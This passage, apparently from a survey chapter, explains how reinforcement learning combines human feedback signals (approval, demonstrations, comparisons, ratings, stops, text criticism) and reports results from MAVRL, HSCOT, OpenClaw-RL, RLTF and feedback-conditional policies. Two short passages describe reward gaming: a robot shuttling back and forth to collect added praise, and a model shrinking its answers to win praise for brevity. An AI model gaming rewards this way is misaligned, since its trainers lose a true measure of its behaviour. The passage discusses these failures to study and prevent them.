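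The corridor example may explain why. If a trainer praises steps forward and ignores steps back, adding the praise to the reward lets the robot gain reward by shuttling back and forth. With action biasing, the praise affects which way the robot steps, but the robot still learns from the task's reward that shuttling earns nothing.

Action biasing can also recover from a trainer's mistake. With gamma at 0.9, stepping forward first is worth 8.1 and stepping back first is worth 7.29. Suppose the robot has learned these values, but the trainer wrongly gives stepping back 1 point of approval. With a weight of 1, stepping back scores 8.29 and the robot chooses it. If the weight shrinks by 2% after each run, as it did in the 2010 experiment, it falls to 0.80 after 11 runs. Stepping back then scores 8.09, so the robot steps forward.

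The weight on predicted approval still has to suit the scale of the task's rewards. Predicted approval typically lay between −2 and 2, while even a good mountain car run lost about 100 points. For a later version of action biasing, Knox and Stone set the maximum weight to 100 in mountain car and 200 in pole balancing. Control sharing avoids the problem because its weight is a probability. But it switches abruptly between two policies, which can make the behaviour hard for a watching trainer to judge.

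That later version let the trainer step in at any time. For each region of the task, the program kept a number between 0 and 1 that rose while someone was training there and faded afterwards, so approval had a large weight in recently trained regions and little elsewhere. Both methods earned more reward than the task-reward learner, even when the trainer arrived only after 20 or 25 runs. Each condition had only three sessions, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

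These experiments used two small tasks and one learning algorithm. In the Pac-Man experiment by Griffith and colleagues, a bonus that affected only the choice of action also did best with an unreliable simulated teacher. But GUIDE, by Zhang and colleagues, added people's ratings to the task's reward and worked well in its mazes, though they did not compare this method with action biasing.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

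Designers can also use the signals one after the other. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) reports that most attempts to combine types of feedback have used demonstrations and comparisons, with the demonstrations mainly as a starting point. It cites Ibarz and colleagues (2018) as an early example. Chatbot developers follow the same order when they train a model first on answers written by people and then on choices between answers.

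It makes sense to use demonstrations before comparisons. A person comparing two clips of a robot falling over can say little about how it should walk. After learning from a demonstration, the robot can produce clips worth comparing, and people can then favour behaviour better than the demonstrator's.

Because the two signals are not added together, their units do not have to match. Their influence depends instead on how much training each stage gets, and the last stage has an advantage. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, preference training for general helpfulness removed many of the refusals a model had just learned from examples. The first stage can also limit the second. If every demonstration goes through the side room, the robot may never produce a clip of another route for people to compare.

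### One reward behind four kinds of feedback

MAVRL (Multi-Feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning) learns from all the feedback at once. Like the reward-rational choice model of Jeon and colleagues, it treats every response as evidence about one hidden reward. For each kind of feedback, it needs a formula for how probable a response would be under a given reward:

- **Comparisons** follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the total rewards of two paths.
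- **Demonstrations** follow a similar formula for each step. The more an action is worth in the long run, the more likely the person is to demonstrate it.
- **Ratings** depend on cut-off points. A 7 means only that the path's total, plus some random error, fell between the cut-offs for 7 and 8. The cut-offs need not be evenly spaced.
- **Stops** become likelier as the robot's regret builds up. The chance of a stop at a given step is 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated regret), where λ (lambda) measures the supervisor's impatience and older mistakes can count for less. With λ at 0.5 and an accumulated regret of 2, the chance is 63%.

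A neural network gives each action in each state an estimated reward and a measure of uncertainty. The program draws possible rewards from these estimates, works out how probable they make all the feedback, and adjusts the network to maximise

sum of the log-probabilities of all the feedback − penalty for straying from a neutral starting guess + consistency term

The consistency term rewards agreement between the two networks. It is included because demonstrations and stops depend on the long-run value of actions, which the second network estimates.

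This method adds up log-probabilities from every kind of feedback, so the designer doesn't have to convert marks into the units of comparisons. The designer still influences the weighting by assuming how reliable each source is. A demonstrator assumed to be nearly perfect counts for more than one assumed to be careless.

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in small grid worlds with computer-generated feedback: 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. Each type left different gaps. The demonstration gave confident estimates along its own path but left much of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more ground but could lead the program to overvalue squares that many paths pass through. Ratings located the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Stops identified the bad regions without showing where to go instead. With all four, the program reliably identified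 both the good and the bad squares.

The table shows the average performance, over ten runs, of policies trained on the learned rewards. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
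| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

In all three grids, the combination of all four types came closer to the true reward than any single type. In LunarLander, however, demonstrations alone did 22 points better than the four types combined, so adding other feedback to a good source can make the result worse.

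The learners in the last column also had an unfair advantage, because they received all the feedback that the others received separately. Baur and colleagues ran another test with the total number of feedback items fixed. In the three control tasks, combinations still matched or beat the best single type. In the grids, one informative type often did better than the same number of items spread over many types, and the best combinations were pairs.

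Averaging separately trained reward models did worse than joint inference, scoring 54.9 in the cliff grid, 47.3 in the trap grid and 59.9 in LunarLander. Baur and colleagues attribute this to the models' different scales and to the loss of information that appears only when the feedback types are considered together. These problems may also explain why the ensemble by Metz and colleagues gave uneven results.

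### A bad source and a repeated one

Joint inference can reduce the harm from some unreliable feedback. Baur and colleagues made one source at a time less reliable than the program assumed. In the cliff and sparse-reward grids, a learner with all four types kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable. Learners with only the unreliable source kept much less, as little as 22% with stops in the sparse-reward grid.

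Bad demonstrations, by contrast, cut the performance of the four-type learner to between 38% and 50% of its normal level, about as low as when all four sources were bad. These grids had only one demonstration, so a single careless example outweighed hundreds of other responses. This is probably because a demonstration contains many pieces of evidence. The program compares the chosen action with all the alternatives at every step, and if its estimate of the demonstrator's reliability is too high, it gives every one of those choices too much weight. Measuring reliability beforehand, as Ghosal and colleagues propose, would be most valuable for demonstrations.

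The program also assumes that, once the reward is fixed, each response is independent of the others. The simulated responses were independent by design, but people's responses are not. A supervisor who stops a robot and then rates the run 2 out of 10 may be reacting twice to one mistake. In the rug example, one choice of the side room raised the robot's belief that the rug matters from 50% to 88%. If the same person then gave an equally strong rating based on the same glance at the rug, the program would raise that belief to 98%, even though the rating added no new information.

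To measure how closely the errors in different kinds of feedback agree, researchers would need people to give several kinds of feedback on the same behaviour. Baur and colleagues leave real human feedback to future work.

### Which feedback to request, and where

Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than other types of feedback, but they found a different order when each type was limited to five answers. Demonstrations then left the fewest candidate rewards, because each one shows that a path is better than many alternatives, while a comparison, correction or emergency stop shows this for only one alternative. This fits the practice of starting with demonstrations and moving on to comparisons, although it doesn't account for the extra time that a demonstration takes.

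Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), chooses the environments before the feedback:

1. List every distinct fact about the reward that feedback could reveal in the training environments, such as "two extra steps are better than crossing a rug".
2. Pick the environment that would reveal the most facts, then the one that would add the most new facts, until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
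3. Within those environments, pick pieces of feedback in the same way.

HSCOT was tested on grids and on rooms containing lava, with 50 layouts of each. The rewards learned with HSCOT led to policies with zero regret on unseen grids and nearly zero in unseen lava rooms. Picking the same amount of feedback at random left more regret in both. HSCOT also needed fewer environments. With demonstrations, it used an average of 4.3 grids, compared with 5.2 for random picking.

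The best type of feedback depended on the task. When the program picked feedback at random in the lava rooms, the robot learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons. Supervisors stopped the robot just before it entered the lava, and avoiding lava was the most important thing to learn. Comparisons helped less because two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched lava.

HSCOT removes duplicate facts, so each counts only once. This is right for the error-free teacher that Larian and colleagues assume. If the teacher makes mistakes, asking the same question again can be useful, provided the second answer is independent of the first.

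The teacher in these experiments also knows the true reward and uses it to pick the feedback. A robot learning what someone wants doesn't know the true reward, so it can't choose feedback this way. It could ask about whatever it is least sure of, and MAVRL's uncertainty estimates might help it choose, but Baur and colleagues have not tried this yet.

### A score and a hint from one reply

A user's reply to a chatbot often contains two kinds of feedback. For example, "You should have checked the file first" shows that the answer was bad and what would have been better. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a training system that uses both kinds and tried it mainly on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own devices.

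After each reply to an answer, a judge model votes several times on whether the answer deserves +1, −1 or 0, and the majority decides the score. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. The system then adds the hint to the original request, and the model that wrote the answer recalculates the probability of each token in it. The model with the hint serves as a teacher for the same model without it.

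Suppose a user dislikes numbered lists. At some point in the answer, the model gave probability 0.6 to starting a list and 0.3 to continuing in plain sentences, while two other tokens shared the remaining 0.1. With the hint, the first two probabilities become 0.1 and 0.8, and the others stay the same. For each of the model's likeliest tokens, the system calculates

advantage = probability without the hint × log(probability with the hint ÷ probability without it)

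and limits the logarithm to a range such as −1 to 1. For the list, the logarithm is −1.79, which the limit raises to −1, so the advantage is −0.6. For plain sentences it is 0.98, giving an advantage of +0.29. The score by itself would only have made the whole answer less likely, including the parts the user had no complaint about.

The system trains on both signals together by minimising

weight 1 × loss from the score + weight 2 × loss from the hint

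with both weights at 1 by default. The limit on the logarithm matters here because of mismatched scales. A hint can make a token thousands of times more or less likely, and such a token could dominate the update. In an experiment with tool use, half of the model's answers ended up so long that the system had to cut them off. With the limit, the share was a fifth.

Wang and colleagues measured the benefit by having a language model play three users: a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first answer to satisfy the user three times in a row, and averaged the count over five trials.

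| Set-up | Score and hint | Score only | Hint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, shared by all three users | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 |
| The same model, trained separately for each user | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, shared | 12.5 | 15.8 | 29.9 |

Learning from hints alone was slow, probably because many replies contain no correction, but hints sped up learning when the system also had the scores. This benefit depended on the quality of the hints. For each correction, the system has several candidate hints and normally picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. When it picked at random, the larger model needed 16.1 sessions, slightly more than with the score alone.

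The combined method, which trains the model, clearly beat two systems that only store information about the user and add it to later requests, but only when the three users shared a model. In that setting, it needed an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for the other two. With one user at a time, it needed 15.0 sessions and both of the others needed 15.1. The simulated users had very simple preferences. The teaching assistant was dissatisfied with any answer under 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!".

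The combined method can count one complaint twice, since the same sentence produces both the −1 and the hint. This may be reasonable, because the hint explains what was wrong, which the score alone cannot do. But a user who explains every complaint will have more influence on a shared model than one who just says "thanks" or "no". Varying the weights on the score and the hint for users with conflicting wishes would show how much this matters.

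### Learning from criticism that will not be there later

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from a related problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A model can often correct its answer after receiving criticism, but users want a good answer the first time. Training a model to do well over both attempts may only teach it to revise.

Their approach, reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), has two versions. In both, the model answers, receives written criticism, and tries again. In *self-distillation*, the program trains the model to give the second answer straight away, without having seen the criticism. The advantage of a second answer is

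score of the second answer − average score of the first answers

Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and all eight are right after criticism. Each second answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If the program had subtracted the second answers' own average reward, as is usual, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the second answers.

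The other version, *feedback modelling*, trains the model to predict the criticism, in addition to ordinary training on the score. The model can then learn even when every attempt fails and gets the same score. It can also use its predictions to criticise and revise its own answers later.

Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on criticism from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results are for first answers, without any criticism:

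| Task | Score only, one attempt | Score only, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, marked from 1 to 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

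In the two-attempt condition, the model also saw the criticism but was trained only on the scores. This worked for Binary Matrix but made almost no difference on the other puzzles. The gains from RLTF were much smaller in mathematics, where the training and test problems came from different collections.

To test whether the wording mattered, Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with a sentence that only marked the answer correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on both the logic puzzles and mathematics. The content of the criticism was therefore useful, but it came from a much larger model, so the experiment does not show how much the learner would gain from a critic no better at the task than itself.

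RLTF does not turn the criticism into a number, but feedback modelling still needs a weight to balance the prediction loss against the score. Self-distillation uses the criticism only to produce better answers, and the score determines which of them the program learns from. A misleading critic can therefore waste attempts, but it cannot make the program reward an answer that the checker rejects.

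### Comments in place of scores

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, left the score out of the training update. They argue that reducing feedback to a number loses too much information, since "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. Numbers can also mean different things in different tasks, because praise is easier to earn for a simple sum than for a difficult program.

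A *feedback-conditional policy* learns to write an answer that fits a given comment. During training, the model sees each comment before the request and learns to produce the answer that received it. A user can then put a favourable comment before a new request to get an answer likely to deserve it. Korbak and colleagues used a similar method in pretraining, but with "good" and "bad" markers instead of whole sentences.

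In the ideal case, the probability of an answer becomes proportional to

probability under the starting model × probability that the answer would receive this comment

Suppose the starting model writes a clear answer 10% of the time and a muddled one 90% of the time, and that the comment "correct and clear" would follow 80% of the clear answers and 10% of the muddled ones. Clear answers with that comment then make up 8% of all answers, and muddled answers with it make up 9%, so conditioning the model on the comment raises the share of clear answers from 10% to 47%. In a second stage, the model writes answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives new comments on them, and trains on the results.

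A small language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the comments and provided the scores for a comparison with GRPO. After both stages, the new method averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 27.0% for the untrained model. Accuracy was 2.5 points lower when the comments were in the style of ordinary users rather than expert reviewers, but still well above the untrained model's. The comments could therefore replace the score in the update, though they did not clearly improve on it.

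Luo and colleagues still used scores to prepare the data. For the first stage, they picked one right and one wrong answer to each problem and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. They reported mathematics and general reasoning separately, so these results do not show whether comments solve the problem of mismatched scales when one model learns several tasks at once.

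The model learned what the comments meant. On MATH500 it scored 68.5% when the program asked for a fully positive comment and 17.1% when it asked for a fully negative one. In RLTF, by contrast, the model learns to give good answers without such a request, and the checker's score keeps it from learning revisions that are no better than its first attempts.

Without such a check, one kind of comment can dominate training. Some favourable comments praised short answers. When the program requested answers that would earn these comments, the model wrote shorter ones, received more praise for brevity, and trained on that praise. Its answers kept shrinking and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues stopped this by removing all comments about length from the requests, after which the answers grew steadily longer.
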